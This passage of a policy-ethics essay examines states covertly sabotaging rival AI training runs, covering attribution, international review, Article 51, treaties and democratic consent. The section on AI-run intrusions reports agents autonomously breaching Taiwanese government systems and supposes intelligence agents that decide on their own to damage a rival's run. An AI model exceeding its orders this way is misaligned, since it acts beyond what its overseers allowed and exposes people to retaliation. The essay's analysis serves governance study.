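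Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that governments can keep talking, and that if talking fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney lists a similar argument, that a state would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. This might work, but only if B detects the attack, and the least visible attacks are near the bottom of the escalation ladder, where the signaling would have to begin.

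*Coercion theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, follows Schelling in describing coercion as a kind of violent communication about intentions and commitment. Covert sabotage could communicate something only if A privately explained it to B's government, which would then no longer blame the damage on an accident.

### Blaming the wrong cause or the wrong state

Under nuclear deterrence, a government that suffers an attack usually knows whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM is weaker because a victim may not identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. States sabotage a project because it threatens them, so the risk of sabotage can deter B even if B would never find out who was responsible.

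They are right that B can decide whether to start a run without knowing who might attack it, just as a shipping company can avoid pirate waters without knowing who the pirates are. But once a run has failed, B has to decide whether anyone attacked it and, if so, who. And if several states have published different thresholds, B has to know whose threshold it crossed before it can comply.

B might see an attack where there was only an accident, and end up retaliating against A for a batch of faulty chips.

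A can misread B's project in much the same way. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate sabotage plans, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Arnold worries equally that a state will miss a real danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centers. A government that expects to miss such advances may attack early to be safe.

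Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is a problem with the AI race in general. MAIM at least includes proposals for inspections and for discussing red lines. This is a fair defense of the inspections but a weaker one of hiding the sabotage, which makes the information worse.

B might also blame a real attack on the wrong state. Suppose a third state, C, ruins B's run to make A and B quarrel. If A has announced that it sabotages dangerous projects, B will suspect A first. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, so C could plant evidence against A. A would deny the attack, but B knows that A would also deny an operation it had carried out.

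A's announced policy thus makes A easy to frame. Disclosing every operation after a fixed time, as M3 requires, would offer some protection, because A could eventually point to a record of admitting what it did. But by then B might already have retaliated. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

According to *AI Security Priorities*, the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but has more trouble producing proof that convinces the public. B's leaders might therefore know that A was responsible but be unable to persuade anyone else. If they retaliated, other states might see it as an unprovoked attack on A.

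An attack that B never suspects avoids these quarrels but creates a different danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. If B's military planned to rely on the model A had spoiled, A would know B was overconfident but couldn't say so without admitting the sabotage.

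### Intrusions run by AI

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion in early July 2026 that the Israeli security firm Dream called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. The attackers' software ran up to eight AI agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-run intrusion but did not name a source. It reported no disruption, so this was apparently espionage, not sabotage.

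AI can remove some of the clues that investigators rely on. A company that runs a model on its own servers may notice that a customer is using it to break into computers, but a developer can't see what attackers do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines. When AI agents carry out most of an attack, they also leave fewer traces of human habits for investigators to recognize.

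But investigators can still catch hackers by other means. Lee also reports that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking tools, which a Chinese contractor group had operated since 2018. The group worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security. AI agents also need computers that someone has to pay for, so investigators will often have something to trace, even if it takes them years.

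It is harder to know what to do about agents that go beyond their orders. Suppose A's intelligence service sends AI agents into B's project only to look around, and the agents decide on their own to damage the run. A could truthfully say that it never ordered sabotage, but B would have little reason to believe it, especially if A had a published policy of sabotage. A would still be responsible for releasing agents it could not control. Wildeford and Delaney also imagine an attack by a swarm of agents with no clear operator. B would then have nobody to negotiate with, and neither A's published policy nor its record of past disclosures would help B much.

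AI may also help defenders. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that large AI projects could use so many AI systems to fix security flaws that covert sabotage becomes less and less feasible. States that had relied on it to deter their rivals would then be left mainly with the threat of missile strikes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM works only if the important leaders already believe in it, and that there may always be one who doesn't. Even if they all do, the two expect MAIM only to delay advanced AI, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build advanced models without huge data centers. They accept that the delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but they prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties.

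### Saying less in public

A might hope to avoid some of these problems by making a vaguer announcement, like the one *AI Security Priorities* proposed in July 2026 for protecting American AI. There are good practical reasons for vagueness. A government that publicly commits itself to a particular response may have to escalate when it would prefer not to. If it names certain AI systems as strategic assets, it may draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are. But if it says nothing, rivals may conclude that they can attack without consequences.

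The proposal suits a policy against theft and sabotage. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to know exactly how the United States would respond, because it can avoid any response by leaving American models alone.

A policy of committing sabotage is different. B wants to train AI models, so it needs to know where the danger threshold is. A could reasonably be vague about how it would respond, as long as it was clear about what would provoke a response. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They say that red lines can't be arbitrarily vague and that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be a useless red line.

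The public version of the policy must also be an honest summary of the classified one. If A talks publicly about dangerous models while its classified policy is to sabotage any rival that gets ahead, the public version is a cover story. B might do everything A asked and still lose its model.

### Demonstrating restraint

B could also try to make A less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. The United States, as the leading state in their argument, corresponds to B in the running example. They argue that this reassurance would serve its own interests, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even for the winner, and avoiding one may matter more to the United States than being able to crush its rivals.

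A promise alone would not be worth much, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make it credible. The leader could make the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI models behave. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or even impossible for the leader to crush a rival later.

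Patell and Guest admit that it is hard for a country to make a promise that will still bind it once it is dominant. A country that gains overwhelming power may no longer care about its reputation, and the officials who made the promise may be replaced or change their minds. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. If a country were certain that its rival would become dominant and wanted to crush it, the measures that Patell and Guest propose would probably not be enough.

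But A is unlikely to be certain. It may doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that B will get it, or that B would use it to destroy A. B then needs only to reduce A's fear enough that sabotage or war no longer seems worth the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

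States must make their commitments to restraint public throughout, because a promise can't reassure a rival who doesn't know about it. Covert sabotage also makes reassurance harder. Patell and Guest cite research showing that a state's reassurances are more credible if it has a reputation for restraint. If B discovers that A secretly ruined B's model, B will have little reason to trust A's promises when A takes the lead. B will also probably hide its next project more carefully, which will make it harder for B to reassure A.

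None of this helps much if A's main fear is that B will lose control of its AI. B's leaders might sincerely promise never to harm A and still build a model that harms everyone. To reassure A, B would have to show that its safety measures work, for example by letting inspectors examine them, and agree to stop building the model if the measures fail.

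## Review by other states and international bodies

A restaurant owner who thinks the place across the street is poisoning its customers can call a health inspector. The inspector may know that a virus is causing the same symptoms all over town, doesn't profit if the restaurant closes, and will ask the cook for an explanation before shutting the kitchen. If the owner instead breaks in at night and wrecks the stove, the cook gets none of these protections, even if the food was bad.

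A is in the owner's position when it sabotages B's training run. A's analysts may have misread the project. Its officials have an interest in finding the project dangerous, because A gains whenever B falls behind. And the people harmed, such as B's engineers, have no say in what A does. Reviewers from other states might know things that A doesn't, would not share all of A's interests, and could hear from B. M3, the rule that limits sabotage to projects past a published danger threshold, requires independent approval but doesn't specify who gives it.

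### Buchanan and Keohane's procedure

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed a review of this kind for preventive war. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, argue that such a war can be justified only within an institution that holds states accountable, including the states that vote against it. The procedure works as follows:

1. A state that wants to use force preventively signs a contract with a diverse group of states, as a condition of getting authorization.
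2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council before acting, and agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards.
3. That body later checks whether the state's claims were accurate and its action proportionate. It also checks the claims of the states that were opposed.
4. The states that misjudged, on either side, face sanctions.
5. If the Security Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which holds its own reviews before and after.

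It is unusual to penalize states for voting against an operation. Without this rule, a state that sells chips to B could vote against every operation and face no penalty if B's model turned out to be dangerous.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the state put the money in escrow beforehand, an arrangement the United States and Iran used in 1981 to end the hostage crisis. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto a report against itself. Buchanan and Keohane borrow an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck and propose that the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the report and the penalties as procedural. A procedural motion passes with nine votes, and no member can veto it.

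A moral critique of the proposal, *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), disputes its argument for preventive force. Even a careful procedure doesn't show that the target is morally liable to attack, just as a fair trial doesn't make an innocent defendant guilty. This is a serious objection to sabotaging B, whose engineers may have broken no rule. A published threshold partly answers it, because B would have crossed the threshold despite a warning. But a warning from someone with no authority over B doesn't make B liable, so much depends on whether B had accepted the threshold.

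### What a closed hearing can keep

Buchanan and Keohane designed their procedure for wars, which nobody can hide for long. If a state never acknowledges its sabotage, almost none of the procedure can be applied, but a closed hearing before a small international panel would preserve much of it.

| Step | If A never acknowledges the operation | In a closed hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with other states | A can sign one, but nobody can tell whether A keeps it | Can be fully public, since it names no target |
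| Evidence beforehand | No outsider hears it | The panel hears it |
| B's side of the story | Nobody asks for it | A stand-in argues for B, and B speaks after disclosure |
| Review afterwards | Nobody knows there is anything to review | The panel compares A's claims with what it learns later |
| Penalties | None | The panel can release A's escrowed money to B |

The hearing for B suffers most. When the government relies on secret intelligence, British immigration courts appoint a special advocate to argue for the person concerned. After seeing the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person. An advocate for B would face the same restriction and could challenge A's reasoning but not ask B's engineers what the model was for, even though their answer might settle the matter quickly.

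Sabotage is also harder to review afterwards than a war. When the United States invaded Iraq to destroy weapons of mass destruction, inspectors could look for them. If A ruins B's training run, the dangerous model never exists, so nobody can test it. The panel could read B's plans and judge whether A's forecast was reasonable at the time, but it might never find out whether the forecast was correct.

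The panel's membership also matters. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article by Buchanan and Keohane, points out that the Security Council already conducts its most important negotiations in secret, and that its effectiveness may depend on this. But the United States and China are both permanent members, so if B is either of them, A can't tell the Council about the operation without telling B.

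Buchanan and Keohane's fallback, a coalition of democracies, would avoid that problem, but by their later article they had come to doubt the idea. They expect excluded powers such as China and Russia to see the coalition as a military alliance against them. They also note that democratic leaders answer to their own citizens and so may discount harm to foreigners. In the AI case, if A is the United States, the coalition consists largely of A's friends, and if A is China, it has no coalition to go to. Any choice of members involves some trade-off, because a larger and more varied panel would give B more reason to accept the verdict but would also be more likely to leak the plan.

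### What a review is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 foreign AI projects look suspicious and 10 of them are dangerous. A's intelligence service flags 8 of the dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones. If A sabotages every flagged project, more than two thirds of its attacks will be mistakes. Now suppose that reviewers stop half of the wrongful attacks and a tenth of the rightful ones.

| | Harmless projects sabotaged | Dangerous projects sabotaged |
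|---|---|---|
| Without review | 18 | 8 |
| With review | 9 | 7.2 |

On average, the review spares nine harmless projects from attack and lets through an additional 0.8 dangerous projects. It is therefore worth having unless missing a dangerous project is more than 11.25 times as bad as attacking a harmless one (9 divided by 0.8).

Review can also strengthen the case for sabotage. Suppose a missed danger is only twice as bad as a wrongful attack. Without review, A's attacks do more harm than good, because stopping 8 dangerous projects prevents 16 points of harm while 18 wrongful attacks cause 18. With review, the attacks prevent 14.4 points of harm and cause 9. Someone who supports sabotage but distrusts A's intelligence service should therefore favor review.

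The result depends on how well the reviewers can tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. If they stopped half of all attacks at random, they would spare nine harmless projects and let through four dangerous ones, and the break-even figure would fall from 11.25 to 2.25. Delay matters too, since a review that ends after B has finished its model has in effect stopped a rightful attack. Buchanan and Keohane accept that waiting has drawbacks. Britain and France had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop.

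### When the danger is a catastrophe

A's security chief could accept this arithmetic and still reject the review. If a missed danger might kill everyone, it is thousands or millions of times as bad as a spoiled training run, far more than 11.25 times, and even excellent reviewers would be too risky because they would sometimes say no.

This argument would also justify sabotaging the projects that A's intelligence service did not flag. Of those 74 projects, 2 are dangerous and 72 are harmless, so sabotaging them all is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than 36 times as bad as a wrongful attack. If the security chief really thinks it is thousands of times as bad, A should sabotage all 100 projects and does not need an intelligence service to choose among them. Presumably A should also shut down its own program. Few people who argue this way would accept these conclusions, which suggests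 that they cite the size of the catastrophe only to avoid review.

The argument also depends on wrongful attacks doing little harm. Suppose that each missed dangerous project has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The extra 0.8 of a project that the reviewers miss then adds 0.08 expected catastrophes. But a wrongful attack could also end in catastrophe, by starting a war or by making B rush and skip its safety tests. If the chance of that is 1 percent, the nine wrongful attacks that the reviewers would have stopped add 0.09. The review is then worth having however bad a catastrophe would be, because the severity counts equally on both sides. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and if the risk from a wrongful attack is far below 1 percent, the security chief is right on this point.

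Many people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to gain from B's failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects several of their statements. In a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

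Amodei and Altman lead companies that build the most advanced models, so believing in the danger evidently doesn't commit a person to stopping every project. Their estimates are also about advanced AI in general and don't show that B's current run is one of the 10 dangerous projects rather than one of the 90 harmless ones. The claim that B's run is dangerous comes from the intelligence service of A, B's competitor, and it most needs an outside check. Reviewers who took the general risk seriously could accept weaker evidence when the possible harm was greater, and they would then stop fewer rightful attacks, but they would still have to see some evidence about B.

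### Reporting under Article 51

States already have to explain some uses of force under international law. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states to report immediately to the Security Council when they act under it. *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions* (Green, 2015) explains that the drafters saw self-defense as a stopgap until the Council could act. Reports were supposed to help the Council step in quickly and examine whether the claim was valid. They also make the state's claim public, though a state with a bad case can use a report as propaganda.

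States comply unevenly with Article 51's reporting requirement. *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), a Just Security article by the think tank Security Council Report, cites Mexico's count of at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025. But India sent no formal report about its May 2025 strikes on Pakistani territory, which it described in the language of self-defense. When several states bombed ISIL in Syria a decade earlier, the United States gave the Council a legal argument, while Britain and France said little except that Iraq had asked for help. A report doesn't automatically lead to a Council meeting, and Green concludes that the requirement is of questionable value today, even though states report more often than they did before the mid-1980s.

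A state that does not report its use of force may still weaken its claim of self-defense. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, much of which had begun as a covert CIA program. According to Just Security, the court said that the lack of a report may be a sign that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defense. Judge Stephen Schwebel dissented, arguing that a state does not lose its right of self-defense by failing to report. He may be right, but the court's point was about evidence, and others may reasonably doubt that a state believes it is defending itself if it tells nobody so.

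Article 51 does not explicitly require a public report. States usually report by letter, which the UN soon publishes, but in the early years some reported orally at a meeting. The equally authoritative French text requires only that the measures be brought to the Council's notice. A could therefore argue that a confidential report would be enough, although B or a state friendly to B might well receive it.

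A's bigger problem is justifying the sabotage as self-defense in the report. Many states hold that self-defense is lawful only after an armed attack has occurred, a position the Non-Aligned Movement reaffirmed in January 2024. The United States and some allies extend the right to imminent attacks. B has not attacked anyone and is not about to, so A's sabotage doesn't qualify even under the broader view. A might instead argue that ruining a computer model isn't a use of force, in which case it would have nothing to report but couldn't claim self-defense.

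### Notice before countermeasures

A's lawyers might next call the sabotage a countermeasure, an act that would normally be illegal but that a state may take to make another state stop its own illegal act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first call on the other to meet its obligations, then give notice that it has decided on countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

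A state may take urgent countermeasures needed to preserve its rights without first giving notice or offering to negotiate, but the Commission's text still requires it to say what it wants. Some governments want more freedom than this. In 2018, the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion must always give notice first, arguing that it could not be right for the law to make the state expose sensitive capabilities. That is a sensible reason to hide the method, but it doesn't explain why a state could not demand an end to the intrusions without mentioning its method.

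None of this helps A much, because a state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act. Unless B has promised not to train such a model, training it breaks no obligation to A. Countermeasures are also meant to persuade the other state to comply, which B can't do if it doesn't know what A is demanding.

If A doesn't rely on self-defense or countermeasures, it can still plead necessity. The Commission allows this plea when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided the act doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The plea suits A better because it doesn't require an earlier wrong by B, although it may be hard to show that an unfinished model poses an imminent peril. But in a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a state relying on necessity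 is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. If A keeps its sabotage secret, nobody else can judge whether it met them.

### Whether secret practice can change the law

A practice becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and accept it as law. The International Law Commission explained in its 2018 work on custom that a practice must be known to other states before it can count. That seems right, since governments can neither accept nor protest against something they have never heard of. Secret sabotage of dangerous AI projects would therefore not become lawful through custom, however many states carried it out.

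Exposure could open covert sabotage to review by other states, but if the responsible state denies involvement, lawyers still have little legal reasoning to assess. Neither the United States nor Israel has publicly offered a legal justification for Stuxnet, so neither has claimed a right that other states could endorse or reject. Just Security notes that what states say when others invoke Article 51 also affects how lawyers interpret it. A state that wants the law to permit sabotage of dangerous AI projects would have to argue for that publicly and consider how other states respond.

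Having to argue openly can also restrain a state. Buchanan and Keohane observe that members of the World Trade Organization are reluctant to defend their own practices with legal arguments that other states could later use to justify protectionism. If A had to defend the sabotage of B's run before other governments, it would have to consider whether it wanted B to use the same defense later.

### Confidential review inside a treaty

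In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty on superintelligence that would give some sabotage of foreign AI programs a legal basis. It bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation and creates a technical body to monitor medium-sized ones, while small runs need no approval or monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, oversees that body. If there is credible evidence that a state is working toward superintelligence in violation of the limits, any member may take "protective actions" against it as a last resort, explicitly including cyber sabotage.

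Under the draft treaty, inspectors may share only information relevant to the treaty, and the Council can ask the technical body to hold closed sessions on a dispute. But a state that takes a protective action must publicly state the action's purpose, the activities and assets it targeted, and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

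This is close to M3, with a few gaps. The state must publish its statement when it acts "or as soon as security permits", which sets no deadline and lets the saboteur decide when security permits. The state needs no prior approval. Council decisions require consensus, so the Council presumably could not find that the United States had acted wrongly unless the United States voted against itself. Franck's procedural votes were meant to solve this problem. The draft also protects secrets mainly from the public and smaller members, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China.

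The draft treats any unauthorized run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes review easier, because the Council only has to establish how large the run was. An estimate of its size may also expose fewer sources than an account of what B's leaders intend. But if some of the 18 harmless projects in the earlier example were over the limit, sabotaging them would no longer count as an error, even though they would still be harmless.

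That is fair to states that signed the treaty. They accepted the limit and promised not to treat measured protective actions as provocations, so a saboteur has the standing that A lacks against B. Buchanan and Keohane also rely on consent in their "precommitment regimes", under which a democratic government authorizes chosen states to intervene if someone violently overthrows it. A legitimate government can revoke that authorization at will. But under the draft treaty, states that never joined or have withdrawn can still be sabotaged, and they can't bring a complaint because only members may do so.

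International review of secret evidence has some precedent. Governments have given satellite images and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff can face criminal penalties for leaking. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving such intelligence. Keeping sources confidential has not stopped the agency from publishing detailed reports of its findings.

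Inspectors could eventually learn a good deal about B's AI program without learning its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data center trusted by both sides, where inspectors would rerun part of a declared computation to check that it was what the owner said, and secure hardware that would let one state test another's model without seeing how it works. Most of these methods need years of research, and existing chips may not be secure against a determined government, but inspectors could visit data centers and count chips right away. All of this requires B's cooperation, which A can't request without revealing its suspicion. But if B agrees and the run proves harmless, A no longer has a reason to sabotage it.

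Closed proceedings are not suspect in themselves. Novak argues that secret negotiations can pass Kant's publicity test, because negotiators could openly state their maxim, which is to make acceptable concessions for the sake of an agreement. She also quotes the political scientists Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge, who think it is often enough to publish the reasons for an agreement afterwards. They add that these need not be the reasons that moved the negotiators. That may be harmless for a trade deal, since voters can judge the deal itself, but it would let A commit sabotage to protect its lead and then publish a statement about safety. A panel that had seen A's internal papers could at least check the statement against them.

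### The realist reply

Realists, who think states act on power and interest whatever the rules, will say that no impartial reviewer exists, because every state capable of judging an AI project competes with B, depends on it or sells to it. They will add that nobody could enforce a panel's ruling against A. When the International Court of Justice decided the Nicaragua case against the United States, Washington rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

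The record of cyber operations also supports the realists, since identifying the responsible state has evidently not been enough to hold it accountable. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven operations that investigators had attributed to states, including Stuxnet, and found that attribution was comparatively strong but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries, and no state has answered for it.

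But if, as the realist argues, no state can judge B's project impartially, then neither can A, and A has the most to gain of any judge. Reviewers can improve on A's judgment without being impartial, as long as their interests differ from A's. Suppose a panel leans toward B and stops three quarters of the wrongful attacks in the earlier example, but also 30 percent of the rightful ones. It spares 13.5 harmless projects and lets through 2.4 dangerous ones, so it is still worth having if a missed danger is less than about 5.6 times as bad as a wrongful attack. That break-even figure is half what it would be without the bias.

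Powerful states also sometimes have selfish reasons to seek approval. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. The Council had not approved the Iraq war, and the United States was paying over 80 percent of the cost in its first months. Covert sabotage is cheap, so A has less need for other states' money. It may still want their help in watching B, or their support if B finds out and retaliates.

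Buchanan and Keohane became less ambitious over time. *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* (2015), their proposal on lethal drones, assumes that governments won't agree to a treaty for the foreseeable future and recommends an informal arrangement they could strengthen later. A preview in Just Security, *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime* (2015), concedes that prior authorization will often be infeasible. Governments would instead have to give a plausible public reason within two weeks of each strike and cooperate with an ombudsperson, who could investigate and publish the results. Buchanan and Keohane expect the arrangement to work mainly by damaging the reputations of states that openly flout the rules.

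That pressure is weak, and it depends on people knowing that a strike took place. Villagers can call the ombudsperson about a drone strike because it leaves a crater, but after a sabotaged training run, B's engineers have only a disappointing model and no reason to complain. An informal regime for AI sabotage would therefore need governments to report their own operations, at least in confidence, and would have trouble detecting one that didn't. Two weeks is also too short if B is still looking for the fault or A's agent is still inside the project. A government could register its reasons before acting, in a sealed file that the ombudsperson opens on a fixed date, so that it couldn't rewrite them after seeing how the operation turned out.

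## Whether citizens can authorize what they are not told

Suppose B discovers that A ruined its training run and retaliates by shutting down part of A's power grid in winter. People in A lose their heating because of an operation their government carried out in their name, with their taxes and without their knowledge. They had no chance to object beforehand, and if B had never found out, A's citizens could not have voted anyone out of office for it afterward.

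A short argument explains what seems wrong with this:

1. A democratic government may act for its citizens only if they have authorized it to.
2. People can't authorize what they don't know about.
3. A's citizens don't know about the sabotage.
4. Therefore A's government had no authority to carry it out.

Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, describes this worry and a related one, that secrecy prevents debate when citizens disagree about how serious a threat is. She cites Eric Boot's criticism of the mass surveillance Edward Snowden revealed, in which an intelligence agency alone decided how much privacy Americans should give up for security. A's intelligence service likewise decides alone that slowing B down is worth the risk of a blackout.

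Nobody disputes that A's citizens don't know. The disagreement is over whether they have to know, and whether a government always needs their authorization.

### Control through representatives

William Colby, who ran the CIA from 1973 to 1976, thought it was enough for citizens' representatives to know. In *Public Policy, Secret Action* (1989), he argues that a democracy must have some secrets and that constitutional decision-making is an ethical process as well as a legal one. He adds that covert action must be a proportionate act of self-defense.

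Colby had made a similar case in a forum that Harper's published as *Should the CIA Fight Secret Wars?* (1984). Congress had ended a CIA operation in Angola in 1975, and the House had recently voted to stop funding the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Colby took this as proof that the American people controlled covert action through their elected politicians. He said that if an operation was a mistake, it would be an American mistake and not just the CIA's.

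Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, replied that the operation in Nicaragua had begun without any public debate. He thought the debate had to come first, because once a government has helped people start a war, it has strong reasons to keep supporting them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who moderated, pointed out that the president had to inform Congress's intelligence committees but did not need their approval; Congress could only refuse the money later.

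Refusing money can control a war that lasts for years, but it is much less useful against sabotage that is over within days. Colby's two examples were also wars that the public had heard about. Leslie Gelb of the *New York Times* told the forum that almost any controversial covert operation ends up in public debate anyway. That was plausible for an army of rebels, but the public won't debate the sabotage of a training run if everyone blames the failure on faulty chips.

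Halperin wanted an open debate on the policy, after which officials could keep individual operations secret. Moynihan doubted that this was realistic, since people can follow only a few issues at a time and governments must often act on a general mandate. Halperin answered that those who do care should be able to find out what their government is doing. A could satisfy him by publishing and debating M3, the rule that limits sabotage to projects past a danger threshold. Anyone who wanted to object to the rule could then do so, though most people in A would never read it.

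Beitz (1989), in *Covert Intervention as a Moral Problem*, thinks the crucial issue is whether any form of accountability is likely to be enough to control the unauthorized use of executive power. He calls Colby's interpretation of self-defense "extremely elastic". This is a serious problem for Colby, because representatives can hold officials to a standard only if some operations would clearly violate it. A's officials could describe the sabotage as self-defense even though B has attacked nobody, and legislators who accepted that description would have trouble finding an operation to reject.

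Even with a perfect procedure, voters who support having an intelligence service have not thereby approved of sabotaging a rival that is at peace with them. Perry (1995), in *Repugnant Philosophy*, grants that the CIA has a legitimacy the Soviet KGB never had, because a democracy lawfully created it, but he denies that this amounts to moral approval of everything the agency might do.

### Leaving security to trusted agents

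McCabe (2021), in *National Security, Self-rule, and Democratic Action*, tries to show that secrecy is compatible with rule by the people. He distinguishes two models of self-rule. In the first, which he names after Rousseau, officials are extensions of the citizens' will, so citizens should direct them as closely as possible and see nearly everything officials do. In the second, which he calls entrusted authority, citizens periodically elect officials and rely on them to work out how to serve the public's interests.

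McCabe thinks both are forms of self-rule, and that entrusted authority often suits national security better. He argues, roughly, that citizens want their government to protect them, but some protection works only if enemies don't know about it, and the government can't tell all its citizens without enemies finding out too. People who authorize a goal tacitly authorize the steps it requires, as someone who asks a mechanic to fix an engine also lets the mechanic open the hood. He concludes that citizens have authorized some secrecy, and even some deception of themselves.

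He sets at least four conditions for such deception:

- The action it supports substantially advances an important goal.
- The action could not succeed without the deception.
- Citizens have not clearly opposed their government's taking such actions.
- The action is not wrong in itself.

A would have trouble meeting the first condition if it were following M2, its rule about rivals that might overtake it. McCabe separates goals that every state has, such as protecting its people from attack, from goals that only some communities choose. Leading the world in AI looks like the second kind, so A's officials can't simply assume that citizens want it enough to accept sabotage. M3 fits the condition better because it is about danger. But only the operation requires deception, since A could publish the rule and still hide its route into B's project.

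The condition about opposition is odd, because citizens can't oppose something they have never heard of. McCabe acknowledges this and relies on leaks, journalists and reports from the people affected to make citizens aware of any action they would strongly object to. This may work for a secret prison, whose inmates can eventually talk. But B's engineers have nothing to report, so A would meet the condition however much its citizens would have objected. A could find out what its citizens think by publishing M3 and seeing how they respond.

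A has another reason to ask. McCabe argues that officials may not do what their citizens overwhelmingly consider immoral, even if the citizens are mistaken, because people can't authorize an agent to do what they believe they have no right to do. If most people in A would think it wrong to sabotage a peaceful rival, the government has no mandate to do so.

Tacit authorization also has limits. A customer who asks for a repair has agreed to let the mechanic open the hood, but not to pay for a new engine without a call first, and certainly not to the use of a part stolen from a neighbor's car. Sabotage raises both problems, because retaliation by B could do great harm to A's citizens, and the sabotage itself damages another country.

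McCabe worries that his argument might also excuse leaders who exaggerate a threat to make the public support what is good for it. He suggests that the cases differ because those leaders set out to change what citizens want, whereas a government hiding an operation from an enemy deceives its citizens only as a side effect. A's officials could apply this distinction by asking whether they would still hide the sabotage if they could tell their own citizens without B hearing. If they would still hide it because voters might object, their reason for secrecy is not the one McCabe's argument allows.

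He also sees a moral hazard. Citizens can enjoy the benefits of a questionable operation without feeling responsible for it, so they have less reason to make sure their government behaves decently. People in A might be glad that their country leads in AI and prefer not to know how it kept that lead.

McCabe mostly sets aside what makes a state legitimate, and he leaves open whether citizens must first openly agree to entrust an area such as security to officials. At least for sabotage, they probably should agree first, just as a car's owner must ask for a repair before a mechanic has the authority to open the hood.

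### What people would have reason to accept

Skerker argues that a security operation does not need citizens' actual consent, because people rarely get a clear chance to consent to a policy and a popular policy may still be immoral. He thinks officials' duty to provide security comes from society's responsibility to protect people's rights. He works out what that duty permits by asking what everyone affected would have reason to accept, much as a stranger giving first aid assumes that an unconscious person would want it.

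Skerker turns this into a procedure for choosing tactics. Officials first list the available tactics. They keep the most reliable, effective, proportionate and efficient ones, then choose the one that best respects people's rights. Respect for rights outweighs all the practical merits combined. A tactic must also be more likely to work than not.

A would struggle to meet the last requirement. In the earlier illustration, only 31 percent of the projects that A's intelligence service flagged were dangerous. With independent review, 44 percent of A's attacks would hit a dangerous project. If success means stopping a dangerous project, most of A's attacks would fail even if its hackers made no mistakes.

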